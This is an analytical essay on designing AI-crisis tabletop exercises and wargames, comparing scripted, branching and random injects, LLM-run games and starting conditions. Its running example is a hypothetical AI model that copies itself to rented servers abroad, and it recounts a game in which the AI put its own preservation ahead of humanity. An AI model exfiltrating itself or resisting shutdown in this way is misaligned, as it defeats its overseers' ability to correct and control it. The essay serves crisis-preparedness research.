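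The most striking result is that no team chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy it the choice of waiting. Many of the players knew about the safety concerns, and some had spent the game lecturing others about them.

Some of this clearly emerged from play. The facilitators presented the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, but the two often spent most of their turns at the same table, planning together without being told to. A scriptwriter might also have made them allies, but would have learned nothing by doing so.

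Other patterns owe more to the rules. The facilitators report that governments usually react too slowly to keep up with the companies, but they also say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. Similarly, they found nationalisation harder in the United States than in China, but American players who tried it had to pass extra checks, which represented opposition in Congress or legal challenges from the company. These assumptions may be sensible, but the games do not confirm them. A scripted failure of containment has the same weakness, but the assumption is easier to see there because it is written down as an event rather than built into a rule or a facilitator's judgement.

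The refusal to delay is stronger evidence, since the team could have agreed to it. But a player who refuses to delay ten minutes before the end of a workshop risks nothing and probably wants to see what happens. The game's victory conditions also reward going ahead.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their record. The three facilitators also designed the game and wrote the paper, and they say they steered its stories both explicitly and implicitly. They regularly shared lessons with each other, so their views are not independent. They filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated and from Europe or North America, so the games' portrayal of China largely reflects Western ideas of it. All five conference games took place at effective altruism meetings, where concern about AI risk is common.

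### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 story, assigns a player to the AI system in its wargame. Its post *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* briefly describes the exercise. People take roles such as the US president, China or the head of a leading AI company, and a facilitator leads them through a scenario like the one in the story. One reader who wanted to help build the online version asked in reply whether a write-up of the exercise existed.

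*AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for a local session by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, describes the game in more detail. Play starts in January 2028, when an American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers. Each turn lasts about 30 minutes and covers one to three months. The facilitator, whose role is called "Reality", plays everyone not represented in the room, judges contested actions, and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. The session takes three to four hours.

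In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI. He played with about a dozen people, including some in the roles of president and chief of staff, and one man who represented the whole AI safety community. Adler began by rolling dice to determine the AI's values, and got a system that was not evil but would put its own preservation ahead of what was right for humanity. In each round, the AI became more capable, including at training still more powerful systems.

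The exercise therefore fixes the speed of AI progress, which follows the AI 2027 forecast, and leaves the response to the players. They decide whether the president trusts the company, whether anyone looks for signs of misalignment, and what the AI does about it. For a loss-of-control exercise, this is an advantage over Intelligence Rising. Unlike a written inject, an adversary who wants to survive can hide, bargain or set the humans against each other, and can change plans when they notice.

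Adler also acknowledges that he is not a superintelligence, and his plans were probably all worse than what such a system could devise. A scriptwriter is no cleverer, but can spend weeks on the AI's plan or simply state that the system got past the safeguards without explaining how. When a human player improvises the AI's moves in half an hour, the other players may conclude that they could outwit a real AI. Or the facilitator may be so generous to the AI that the players conclude resistance is pointless.

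Organisers have begun to try using AI to play the adversary. *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a report from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, describes a game in which an AI player took the Russian side in a NATO crisis in the Arctic. The game had five turns, covering about 24 hours. The organisers recorded everything the human and AI players produced and assessed whether the AI's behaviour fitted known patterns of Russian strategy. There is no comparable record of how an escaped AI system behaves, so organisers of a loss-of-control exercise could save the transcript but would have little to check it against.

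The AI Futures exercise is also somewhat circular. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues say in *AI 2027* that more than a dozen tabletop exercises, with hundreds of participants, informed the story. The story now sets the pace for new sessions, so if players end up in a situation that resembles it, that only weakly supports the forecast.

### Players who avoid the crisis or reach it too late

The main objection to letting events emerge from play is practical. A government gives its ministers an afternoon to practise responding to an AI that nobody can stop. If events depend on the players, the ministers may prevent the escape in the first hour and never face that situation. Or they may argue about export controls for most of the afternoon and have only a few minutes left to deal with the runaway system.

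Intelligence Rising shows that the second problem is common. Several teams often reach radically transformative AI on the final turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the final negotiations, held under time pressure, usually fail to satisfy both states, and they describe hasty agreements that break down into conflict in the closing minutes. They treat this as a warning about real races, and it may be one. But a turn stands for two years, so ten minutes of bargaining at the end of a workshop might stand for several months of diplomacy, and some of those talks probably failed because participants had to leave.

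Designers can reply that avoiding the crisis is a result worth having, because the organisers should want to know how the ministers prevented the escape. In Intelligence Rising, pausing development before the most advanced systems arrived often averted a catastrophe. This reply depends on whether a real government would make the same move, and the facilitators say that such caution is perhaps less realistic. But if ministers stop the crisis with a power that their country actually has, they have found something useful that a script would have hidden.

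Designers can also build the pressure into the rules. In the AI Futures exercise, the AI keeps improving regardless of what the players say, so they can't spend the afternoon discussing the world they started with. The exercise also starts late in the AI's development, when it is already doing an engineer's job. If play is still too slow, the facilitator can move the clock forward. The Irregular Warfare Center's *Utopia or Oblivion?* describes a wargame on climate change and new weapons in which the organisers jumped from 2026 to 2036 midway through. An AI exercise could jump from the decision to deploy a model to the morning when it stops following instructions, and carry over whatever the players had done about monitoring and emergency powers.

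More time would help too, but longer exercises are hard to arrange. Few ministers will attend a full-scale wargame, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues estimate takes days to play, sometimes more than a week, and from several months to a year or more to plan.

These replies are good enough for organisers who want to discover how a crisis might develop, or what players would do to prevent it. They are weaker when a government wants to test one specific decision. Starting the scenario late and skipping ahead in time make it more likely that ministers will face a runaway model, but not that a foreign official will offer to cut the model's power while there is still time to accept. Organisers who need to see how ministers answer that offer have to arrange for someone to make it.

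## The case for conditional and random events

An organiser can guarantee the foreign official's offer without fixing when it comes. The staff script the telephone call in advance, and a controller makes it as soon as the ministers ask where the rented servers are, or at 14:40 if nobody has asked. If the ministers have already had the servers shut off, the controller uses another script instead, in which the same official asks what was running on them.

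If organisers prepare conditional and random events in advance, the staff have their material ready and the players' decisions still affect what happens. The drawbacks are that two groups may face different crises and some of the prepared material will go unused.

### Triggers by time and by milestone

Masaryk University in the Czech Republic has built a web application, the INJECT Exercise Platform, that automates this. *From Paper to Platform* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. Teams respond to injects through tools, which are simplified imitations of real programs such as an e-mail client or a browser. A milestone is a true-or-false condition that records whether a team has reached an important point, such as answering a manager's question. The platform sends an inject after a set time, when a team completes a milestone, or when the team fails to complete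 one.

In their example, students act as a university's incident response team. The first inject reports a phishing e-mail. Several employees have typed their passwords into a fake website, and an attacker has used the passwords to read sensitive files and delete others. After that, a team can trigger a new inject by taking an action or by leaving a query unanswered for too long. A trigger on inaction would be useful in a loss-of-control exercise, because ministers who keep postponing a decision have in effect decided to wait, and the staff can use the trigger to give that delay consequences.

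Each team moves at its own pace, so fast teams don't sit idle. This works because the teams play separately. Cabinets that have to negotiate with each other need a shared clock, or one will call about an event that the other won't hear of for half an hour.

Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2026), in *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education*, draw lessons from 25 exercises on the platform with 743 trainees, mostly undergraduates. Designers struggled most with milestones, because they think in stories but have to write conditions for the software. Some exercises flowed well on paper but stalled when trainees missed a step that the designer had thought obvious, because the milestone stayed false and the next inject never came. The cabinet exercise would stall in the same way if the official's call depended entirely on a question that no minister asked. The 14:40 deadline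 prevents this, much as a contingency inject does when a controller releases it by hand.

Pacing also broke down when several teams reached a point that an instructor had to assess, because some waited while others went on. These lessons come from trainee questionnaires and discussions among eight instructors, so they are good evidence about running such exercises but weaker evidence about what people learn. Researchers also use data from such exercises to study what makes teams succeed, as in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026). *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2026) compares automated assessment of teams with instructors' scores.

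### Branches chosen by the players' last decision

At a branch point, the staff have a different inject ready for each decision the players might make. Suppose the ministers' first inject is a message from the AI company. Over the weekend, its most capable model opened connections to servers abroad without any employee asking it to. The company doesn't know why, and its investigators want six hours to find out. Eleven hospitals use the same model to schedule operations. The ministers can order a shutdown now or wait for the investigators.

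Real organisations also have to decide whether to keep watching a faulty AI system or step in. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and she lists guidance on this decision among the topics for an incident policy.

The staff decide the ground truth before writing either branch, and it has to be the same in both. In this example, the model is sending copies of itself abroad, and the first copy is nearly complete. The next injects might look like this.

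| | If the ministers order a shutdown | If the ministers wait |
|---|---|---|
| Next inject, from the company | "The model is off. The hospitals have gone back to paper and postponed 140 operations. We lost the connection records that were still in the machines' memory, so we can't tell you where the data went." | "The hospitals are working normally. We traced the data to a rented server abroad and have its address. In the past hour, the model has started sending data to two more servers, which we haven't found." |
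| What the choice gained | No more data leaves the company. | The ministers have an address to give the host government. |
| What it cost | Patients wait, and the investigators lose evidence. | There may soon be three copies instead of one. |
| Next decision | Should the hospitals restart an older model from the same company? | Should the company shut the model down now, or watch until it finds the other servers? |

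A pair of outcomes in which the shutdown works and waiting ends in disaster would be easier to write, but players would learn from it which answer the writer preferred. They would then probably spend the rest of the exercise trying to guess the writer's next preference.

Some groups will give an answer that the staff didn't prepare for. A technical adviser might well suggest cutting the model's outside connections but leaving it running. That would stop the copying and save the records in memory, but the hospitals would still lose their service. A controller can put this result together from the two pages in about a minute, because the ground truth determines what would happen. Making the ministers choose one of the two written options would be mild railroading.

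#### How many paths six runs can cover

Three two-way branch points give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths, so six runs cannot cover them all and will usually repeat some. If every decision were as unpredictable as a coin toss, six runs would follow 4.4 different paths on average. Real groups probably decide more alike than that. If nine groups in ten order the shutdown, there is a 53% chance (0.9⁶) that all six do so and the page written for groups that wait goes unused.

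This is a serious loss for a designer who wants to compare groups. All six groups face the same first decision, but by the third branch point only one or two may have arrived by the same route. The designer can put the most important decision before the first branch, or have the branches rejoin later. In the example, both cabinets could receive the foreign official's offer at 14:40, but their answers would be harder to compare because only one cabinet would already have the server's address.

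For a designer who wants variety, the main drawback of branching is the extra work. If a scenario has three decisions with two options each and the paths never rejoin, the staff have to write 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 follow-up injects, and each group sees three of them. If the paths rejoin after every decision, six injects are enough. The players' choices then affect what happens next but not how the crisis ends, unless the staff carry the consequences forward by hand.

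### Random draws

HAIWIRE is a card game about AI incidents from IQT Labs, part of In-Q-Tel, an investment organisation that works with US intelligence agencies. In one opening, a company's chess-playing robot has broken the finger of its seven-year-old opponent. The players act as the company's management and then draw an inject, which might be that their employees are furious because they learned about the accident online.

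IQT Labs' *HAIWIRE Short Play Rules* set the number of injects by the colour of the incident card: two for green, three for yellow and four for red. The group has about two minutes to agree on a response to each inject, then rolls a ten-sided die. The response fails on a roll of 1 to 7, and the problem remains. It partly succeeds on an 8 or 9, and the players discard that inject. A 10 resolves the whole incident. The dealer may replace any card before reading it aloud, mainly to avoid subjects that would upset players.

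Most of the incidents are faults in ordinary products, and no model escapes, but the format would work with other cards. For example, the organisers of the cabinet exercise could write twelve cards and draw four for each run. The twelve could include a newspaper that has the story, a second country that reports the same strange connections, and a safety researcher who resigns from the company.

If each run draws four events from a deck of twelve, any one event has a 1 in 3 chance of coming up in a given run. The chance that it comes up in none of six runs is (2/3)^6, or about 9%, so on average about one of the twelve events will go unused.

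A designer who wants variety can easily accept this, because six runs will show about eleven of the twelve events, in combinations that nobody planned. The draw is much worse for comparing groups. The researcher's resignation will reach about two of the six, and any two groups will have only one or two cards in common. *AutoBnB-RAG* (2025), a study in which language models play a similar cybersecurity game, leaves out the game's inject cards to keep the evaluation controlled.

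Organisers can recover some of the loss by not reshuffling the deck between runs. Three runs then use up all twelve cards, and six runs show each event twice. If one event is the reason for holding the exercise, they should take it out of the deck and script it.

Backdoors & Breaches, a game in which players have to uncover four hidden stages of a cyberattack, combines chance with triggers. In the digital version that Anwar and Liu built (*AgentBnB*, 2025), players roll a twenty-sided die to see whether a procedure works, and an inject arrives on a 1, on a 20 or after three failures in a row. A 2025 SeaGL conference session, *Learn practical skills TODAY to prepare for AI Incident Response*, taught an expansion of the game for AI incidents.

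### Language models that write injects or play the responders

A language model could in principle write new material whenever players do something the script doesn't cover. Hays and White (2024), in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, propose having ChatGPT write and lead cybersecurity exercises. Their main argument is cost. An outside firm typically charges $30,000 to $50,000 for an exercise, and CISA's guidance suggests at least three months of planning, whereas one engineer could practise with a chatbot every week. They illustrate the method with sample prompts and replies.

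*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, a system that can invent a scenario, write injects, play the participants and decide what their moves achieve. Hogan and Brennen had it play HAIWIRE, with one simulated player standing in for the whole group. The game took less than a minute, compared with twenty minutes or more for human players. In the published sample, the player responds to the chess robot's accident with six measures, from an apology to long-term research. All are sensible, but the player never has to choose between them, whereas ministers with twenty minutes would.

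Hogan and Brennen used another game, about two countries and a disputed province, to test more closely whether the leaders' personalities affected the outcome. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two peace-minded leaders, in 4 with one hawk, and in 14 with two hawks. Personality clearly mattered, though they caution against trusting the raw probabilities. They also report that when the model decided outcomes poorly, it usually repeated itself from one move to the next or gave players plans they had never stated. Inventing a player's plan is a serious fault in an exercise, because there is no point in letting events depend on decisions if the system gets the decisions wrong.

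Later trials included human players. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game held in April 2025 in which six people worked with AI assistants on a geopolitical crisis. The players gave the experience an average rating of 4.25 out of 5, and three quarters said that their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. Some players evidently did not answer, since three quarters of six is not a whole number. The system can generate injects from players' decisions, but the published survey results are about the assistants and don't show whether the injects were good.

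Anwar and Liu gave a single human player a team of language models and tested the game with four graduate students, who said they preferred it to the physical cards. A knowledge quiz was too easy to show whether the students had learned anything. An earlier study, *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models* (Liu, 2024), used language models for all the defenders, in teams with and without a leader. Researchers can score such a game because the hidden attack cards give it a right answer, but they have no comparable answer for scoring a cabinet's decision on whether to shut down a model.

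In November 2025, NSI, an institute at George Mason University, ran an Arctic crisis game that put an AI adversary against fifteen NATO attachés and other senior officers. When Norway tried to board a Russian drilling platform, the AI player sent armed coast guard ships, protested to the United Nations, banned some oil exports and staged media footage. The officers then disagreed about whether to press on or hold back. But Russia specialists found the AI player too rational, and participants thought it sometimes applied pressure regardless of what NATO did. The organisers had written triggers into its instructions, such as one that raised the Russian defence ministry's weight in decisions by 0.1 if NATO used force. These adjustments were too small to change the AI player's behaviour much, so it could still seem scripted even though it improvised every move.

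The most careful recent designs limit the language model's role. *Model-Based Authoring of SOC Simulation Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a system in which designers fix the facts and the timeline, and a language model writes only selected text, such as the description of a security alert. The model therefore cannot change the ground truth. Vykopal and colleagues reached a similar division of labour through practice. AI assistants helped them keep a character's e-mails in one voice, produce variants of an inject and find gaps in the milestones, but did not replace human judgement about the exercise's goals, logic and difficulty.

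Other projects go further with less evidence. Vykopal and colleagues mention a platform on which AI agents generate injects in response to players' decisions, but its developers had only proposed how to evaluate it. *Rehearsing the Future*, a post introducing a free single-player game about an election crisis, describes an AI game master that runs the story and plays all the other characters. The post also raises the questions of whether a single-player game can capture what makes these exercises valuable and whether it is responsible to let AI do the scoring.

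None of these trials tested whether model-written injects lead to better decisions or more learning than human-written ones. Several also used models that are now old, so faults such as repetition may now be less common. For now, simulated players seem most useful for testing an exercise before people play it. At a minute per game, staff could run all eight paths of a branching exercise twenty times each in under three hours and look for injects that contradict each other. These runs would be little help in predicting what ministers will do.

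### Writing cost, unequal difficulty and arbitrary chance

The most practical objection is the effort of writing the events. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that two attack paths for a three-day cyber defence exercise took experts up to 30 person-months. Those attacks had to work on real software, and a page for ministers takes far less time. But Vykopal and colleagues found that a first exercise takes longer to build than designers expect, even with software to deliver it, because a change in one part affects the others.

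Their main answer is reuse. Once a scenario works, running it for a new group takes little extra effort, and they ran one about a lost mobile device eleven times. An AI crisis scenario will probably become outdated sooner, since the model abilities and company safeguards it describes may change within a year. The branching structure could last longer than the technical details. Pages that nobody reads can still be useful. Hays and White note that if a team never orders a sweep of its network, it won't find the attacker's second foothold, and that this tells the organisers something about the team.

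Unequal difficulty matters when anyone intends to judge the players. A cabinet that draws four mild events may look more competent than one that draws four terrible ones. *Complication Cards*, a set of classroom materials on cyber incidents, advises teachers to start with milder complications and to hold them back from a team that is already struggling. This is probably good teaching, but it makes results even harder to compare, because the weakest teams get the easiest crisis. To make results easier to compare, organisers could sort the twelve cards into four piles of three by severity and draw one from each. Every event would still have a 1 in 3 chance of being drawn, and no group would get only mild ones. The staff would have to judge severity themselves, and they may be wrong about which events players will find hard.

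The objection about arbitrary chance is strongest against HAIWIRE's die, which gives every response a 1 in 10 chance of resolving the incident, however good the response is. Players who notice this have little reason to think hard, and those who lose may blame the die and learn nothing. The rules for longer games reduce this problem by making the die optional and letting one player act as the "Conscience of the Community", who considers how well the group dealt with the harm, regardless of the roll.

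Some randomness is worth keeping because luck affects real crises and because it adds to the variety of situations in a game, as Goodman, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025) note in *Seeding for Success*. Backdoors & Breaches ties luck to preparation by giving a bonus to procedures the defenders have already written down. In an AI crisis exercise, a cabinet with a tested shutdown plan could get better odds than one that has to improvise, though someone would still have to decide how much better.

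A simpler rule is to use chance only for events outside the players' control. A draw can decide whether a newspaper gets the story or whether a second country reports the same connections, but the ground truth determines whether the shutdown works. The staff can make the draw before the ministers arrive and remove any card that contradicts the rest of the scenario.

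## Choosing the starting conditions

Starting conditions are a scripted event, since the organisers fix them before play and the players cannot change them. In most exercises they are the largest scripted event. In the cabinet exercise, the organisers decide in advance that an AI model could copy itself, that nobody stopped it, and that the company told the government, and no later inject determines as much.

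Designers who want events to emerge from play still have to write the starting conditions, which limit what can happen. In Intelligence Rising, the designers fix the teams, their scores and the technology tree before the first turn. Teams choose how fast to advance through the tree, but they can't discover that progress stops halfway. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, dice can determine the AI's values, but no roll can produce a world in which nobody has built the AI.

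### What the designer has to fix

Here are seven conditions that an AI crisis exercise needs, with invented entries for the cabinet scene.

| Condition | Entry for the cabinet exercise | What it settles for the players |
|---|---|---|
| Date | A Monday about a year from now | Which governments, treaties and technologies they can assume |
| What the AI can do | It can finish a week-long software project alone and copy itself to rented servers. It cannot build hardware. | Whether containment is possible |
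| How widely people use it | Eleven hospitals, two banks and the tax office depend on it. | What a shutdown would cost |
| Who leads | The developer is four months ahead of a foreign rival. | Whether a pause looks dangerous, and whose help they need |
| Past incidents | The developer stopped one earlier escape attempt within an hour. | Whether the first report looks routine or alarming |
| Laws and plans | Developers must report serious incidents. No law lets ministers order a shutdown. | Whether they can act at once or must first find the authority |
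| What each player knows | Only the technology minister has read about the earlier attempt. | Who has to inform or persuade whom |

The AI's abilities need the most precise wording, because players can spend half an hour arguing over whether a "highly capable" system could break into a bank. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, avoided this ambiguity in its AI scenarios by defining each condition as a true-or-false statement. For example, automated AI research means that AI agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, and a clear front-runner means a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors.

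Conditions can also contradict each other. An American company cannot be a year ahead of every competitor if the United States is less than a year ahead of China. The Centre listed 25 possible conditions and kept nine, dropping those that were mainly causes or consequences of others. For instance, it left out the number of people using AI because that depends on what the systems can do, whether their safeguards work and how hard companies compete. The designer of a crisis exercise still has to state how many hospitals use the model, but should work that out from the other conditions.

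A 2025 workshop that CIGI helped run in Ottawa suggests how much a single starting condition can matter. About 30 officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered several futures, including one in which a single actor controls a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. Participants discussed this future once with an American owner and once with a Chinese owner. With an American owner, they feared nuclear strikes and a military coup but also debated what problems the AI might solve. With a Chinese owner, they named no benefits, and some called it the worst thing that could happen. The comparison is loose because the groups may have included different people, but the written assumptions about the AI were the same, and participants supplied the rest from their opinions of the two countries.

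### Near futures, published scenarios and contrasting futures

RAND sets its "Day After" AGI exercises 12 to 18 months ahead. According to Smith and colleagues, the organisers tell players to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed much and that today's vulnerabilities remain, unless the briefing specifies otherwise. The organisers chose a short horizon to explore what a crisis could look like soon, given how quickly AI is improving.

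Starting from existing laws and institutions keeps the briefing short and lets officials use what they know about their own agencies. A treasury official doesn't have to learn an invented banking law before she can say what would happen if the payment system failed. For a two-hour exercise with no preparation, this is probably the best choice.

But leaving everything else as it is today is also an assumption. It gives the AI another year or more of progress and governments almost none, so the players are likely to find their country unprepared. That is a fair test of today's arrangements, but weaker evidence of how ready the country will be when such an AI arrives, because officials may have passed laws or protected power stations by then.

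Organisers can instead begin partway through a published scenario, as the AI Futures Project does with a game built around its AI 2027 story. This gives organisers a consistent history, including details that a small staff would struggle to invent. They also adopt the scenario's forecast of how fast AI improves and any earlier events they leave unchanged, such as the theft of a leading model. Players who have read the story may expect it to continue as written.

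Five futures in the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* could serve the same purpose. The Centre offers them as starting points for policy planning. Each lists its assumptions and has one opening that later splits into two endings, and organisers could start play at the split. In Plateau, for example, the leading company bets on one enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the new system disappoints and investors leave. In the other, it works, a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download, and outsiders remove that model's safeguards in December 2027. A cabinet could start play at that point, with uncensored copies spreading and no way to recall them.

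The Centre and CIGI both chose contrasting futures so that planners can see whether a policy works in more than one of them. CIGI combined five possible rates of AI progress, two levels of human control, and three patterns of competition (many leading developers, two, or one). From the resulting 30 combinations, it developed five futures, favouring extreme ones because planners tend to neglect them. The Centre's nine true-or-false conditions give 512 combinations. Its staff discarded those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and grouped the rest.

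The number of combinations can make the choice look more systematic than it is, since two designers with the same grid could defend quite different selections. CIGI paired its less advanced AI systems with fairly good human control, partly because control seems more feasible for them, and reserved uncontrollable AI for a superintelligence. One of the milder futures mentions loss of control as a risk, but none of the five centres on the scenario a cabinet would need to practise containment, in which an AI only somewhat better than today's has escaped control but might still be stopped.

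Playing through a set of contrasting futures also takes time, and CIGI had a full day. A government with two hours would do better to play one future thoroughly than five briefly.

The three practices are also not independent of each other. Experts from RAND and the AI Futures Project commented on the Centre's drafts, as did the two people who wrote CIGI's report. If exercises in Washington, Ottawa and Brussels begin from similar premises, it may only be because their designers have read each other's work.

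### One escape with three starting points

Suppose an AI model copies itself to a rented server abroad on Friday night. The developer notices on Monday morning and tells the government. On Wednesday, a newspaper publishes the story. The organisers could begin play before the developer detects the escape, when it does, or after the public finds out.

| Play begins | Decisions still open | Decisions the designer has already made |
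|---|---|---|
| Friday afternoon, before detection | Should the developer limit the model's internet access? Who may order a shutdown? Should the government arrange emergency contacts with countries that host large data centres? | The model is able to escape and will try. No one has noticed any sign of it. |
| Monday morning, at detection | Should the developer shut the model down or watch it? Should ministers ask the host country to cut the power? Whom should they tell, and how soon? | The safeguards failed. The developer took more than two days to notice, then chose to tell the government. At least one copy exists. |
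| Wednesday, after public disclosure | What should ministers tell the public? Should they use emergency powers? Should other companies suspend similar models? How should ministers answer allies who learned about it from the newspaper? | Everything fixed in the Monday version, plus how far the copies have spread, the failure to keep the secret, and what the ministers themselves did for two days. |

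A Wednesday start is the hardest to write fairly, because the designer has to script two days of the players' own decisions. A minister can reasonably object that she would have ordered a shutdown on Monday. It helps to script decisions that most of the players would defend. For example, the designer might write in the briefing that they did order the shutdown and it worked on the developer's machines, but two copies abroad survived.

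A Friday start gives the players the most freedom, but they need a reason to be meeting. For example, the developer might be asking for permission to connect the model to the hospital network. The players know the exercise is about loss of control, so they will probably demand precautions that no real cabinet would consider on an ordinary Friday. If they cut the model's internet access, the organisers must either let the precaution work or invent a way around it.

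Starting on Monday is best for testing decisions about containment, because the ministers face a crisis and can still affect how it ends. Friday suits organisers who want to find out which precautions are missing, and Wednesday suits those who want to practise public communication or the use of emergency law.

A scenario that starts with more damage doesn't have to give players more knowledge. Robot Insurgency begins after people have died and the public has learned of the harm, but before anyone has identified the culprit.

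### Working backwards from the crisis

Any starting point leaves some earlier decisions out of play. Backcasting lets players consider those decisions after the crisis is over, when they return to the present and ask what earlier action would have prevented the crisis or made it less damaging.

RAND used this method long before it ran exercises about AI. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993), written for the US Air Force, examined how the United States might respond to the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Its four scenarios covered the collapsing Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia, and 239 people took part in at least one. Groups of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president and wrote a decision memo at each of three steps.

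In the first step, "The Day Of", something critical changed, such as a country threatening to use a nuclear weapon. In the second, "The Day After", someone had used one. In the last, "The Day Before", the groups went back months or years and considered which policies, adopted now, would make the crisis less likely or limit the harm.

Smith and colleagues credit this method as the inspiration for RAND's AI exercises. In two of the Robot Insurgency runs, backcasting led players to consider putting shutdown switches into robots, vehicles and other networked products. They worried about security, civil rights and whether the government could work with so many manufacturers. Some thought the switches would have to be physical, in case an attacker had taken over the software. A cabinet in the middle of the attack would have little use for that discussion, because it cannot fit switches to products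 people already own.

The nuclear exercises centred on the use of nuclear weapons, but they also led many participants to conclude that the United States should concentrate on stopping such situations from becoming possible. A three-step exercise that ends with prevention may encourage that conclusion, but it at least lets players reject the position the designer put them in.

The weakness of backcasting is that players tailor their proposals to the scenario they have just seen. After watching a model copy itself to rented servers, they will want strict rules for renting servers, but the next model may use a stolen laptop. Organisers can check for this by asking which proposed measures would also have helped if a thief had taken the model, or if the developer had never noticed the copy.

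Millot and colleagues also considered a game with one team as the United States and another as a new nuclear power. They rejected it partly because games might develop so differently that the participants' strategies would be hard to compare, and partly because running the games would distract the researchers from observing them. RAND's preference for a fixed crisis therefore goes back more than thirty years.

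### Does a premise have to be plausible?

Some players arrive at an AI exercise believing that the crisis could never happen. Organisers usually ask them to set that doubt aside, because two hours is too short to agree on the future of AI and then practise responding to it. CIGI asked people to keep an open mind about each future and consider, "What if they occurred?" It argues that even a five percent chance of human-level AI or superintelligence within five years would oblige governments to plan for it. RAND similarly emphasised loss of control in Robot Insurgency because the potential harm is so large, while acknowledging that it is unclear how the risk might arise.

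CIGI also asked its participants to accept reassuring premises. It included a future in which AI progress stalls, which it calls highly unrealistic given recent trends, and the premise that people can reliably control a superintelligence, which it doubts. Planners learn something from cases they think unlikely, and an exercise with only probable events would leave out most disasters.

Critics reply that a scenario about misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, has its finding built in. For example, CIGI's rogue superintelligence scenario assumes that once such a system can outthink humanity, "it is most likely too late to stop it". The participants considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and recognised that this could cause mass starvation. CIGI's summary of their recommendations treats avoiding the situation through international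 agreements as the most important strategy. That may well be right, but it follows from the assumption that a later response would probably fail, and the workshop provides no evidence for it beyond that assumption.

The critics are right to object to premises that fix the outcome, but their case is weaker against premises that only set up the initial problem. If players accept that a copy of the model is running abroad, the organisers can still learn whether anyone knows who is authorised to request a power cut. That finding is valid regardless of how likely the escape was, but it isn't evidence that an escape is likely.

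Designers can therefore ask players to accept fewer assumptions. The ministers need to accept that the copy exists, but not that the model wanted to escape, since it might have followed a badly worded instruction or a thief might have moved it. A minister who thinks that misaligned AI is science fiction can still play. Above all, the briefing should leave open whether anyone can stop the system. Several participants in CIGI's closing discussion suggested looking for things a superintelligence would be bad at, which is useful only if the organisers haven't already decided whether such weaknesses exist.

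### How quickly premises age

The first turn of Robot Insurgency is set in late 2025 or early 2026, which has now passed. When the runs began in spring 2025, the crisis was less than a year away, closer than the 12 to 18 months RAND stated.

Organisers who reuse the scenario can change its date quickly, but checking what else has changed takes longer. In all four runs, players thought a back channel to China about rogue AI would be helpful. Organisers have to find out what contacts the two governments now have and tell the players, or some may spend the session asking for a channel that already exists.

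RAND's rule that everything else stays as it is today partly solves this, because players bring their knowledge of current laws, models and incidents. But two groups that read the same briefing a year apart can then start from different conditions. Anyone who wants to compare them should record what "today" included for each run.

Scenarios can go out of date before they are finished. The Centre for Future Generations worked on its scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025, and found that one or two months of AI development could substantially change the expected path. During that time, it revised the ending of one scenario because of powerful new Chinese models that anyone could download. In its Plateau scenario, AI progress has largely levelled off by late 2026. It is now late 2026 and progress has not levelled off, so organisers who want to use this scenario would have to move the plateau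 to a later date.

Changing a date in a scenario can also change its premise. CIGI held its workshop in 2025 and published its report in 2026. In the report's stalled future, AI in 2030 is only slightly better than in 2026, although one table still compares it with 2025. After a year of rapid progress, a stall leaves the world with considerably more capable AI than a stall a year earlier would have.

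Real events can also make a premise easier to believe. One of RAND's nuclear scenarios concerned the loss of central control over an existing arsenal, and the Soviet Union had broken up by the time Millot and colleagues published it. They wrote that this type of scenario now looked quite plausible. When an invented crisis partly comes true, organisers no longer have to persuade anyone to take it seriously, but players who remember the real event may expect the fictional one to end the same way.

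## Injects about model theft and capability announcements

In the cabinet exercise, the developer starts four months ahead of a foreign rival. An inject can erase that lead by reporting that someone has stolen the developer's best model or that the rival has announced a better one. No AI has escaped human control at that point, but ministers who would have paused a dangerous model while their country was ahead may refuse to once they think the rival has caught up. A stolen copy also runs without the developer's monitoring, so if it misbehaves, the people who know the model best can't see this or switch it off.

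### What a theft inject has to settle

Before writing an inject about model theft, the staff need to know what was stolen, who stole it, when, and whether the thief can use it. The players may learn only some of this, but each answer changes what they should do as ministers.

A thief can take a model's weights or the research methods behind it. RAND describes weights as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. They are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough suitable computers can run the model. Research methods exist in code, documents, messages and people's heads, as RAND notes in separate work on protecting them. They are also very valuable because they reduce the computing power a developer needs. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models.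 At that rate, a rival whose methods are sixteen months out of date would need four times as much computing power to match the developer, unless it stole the newer methods.

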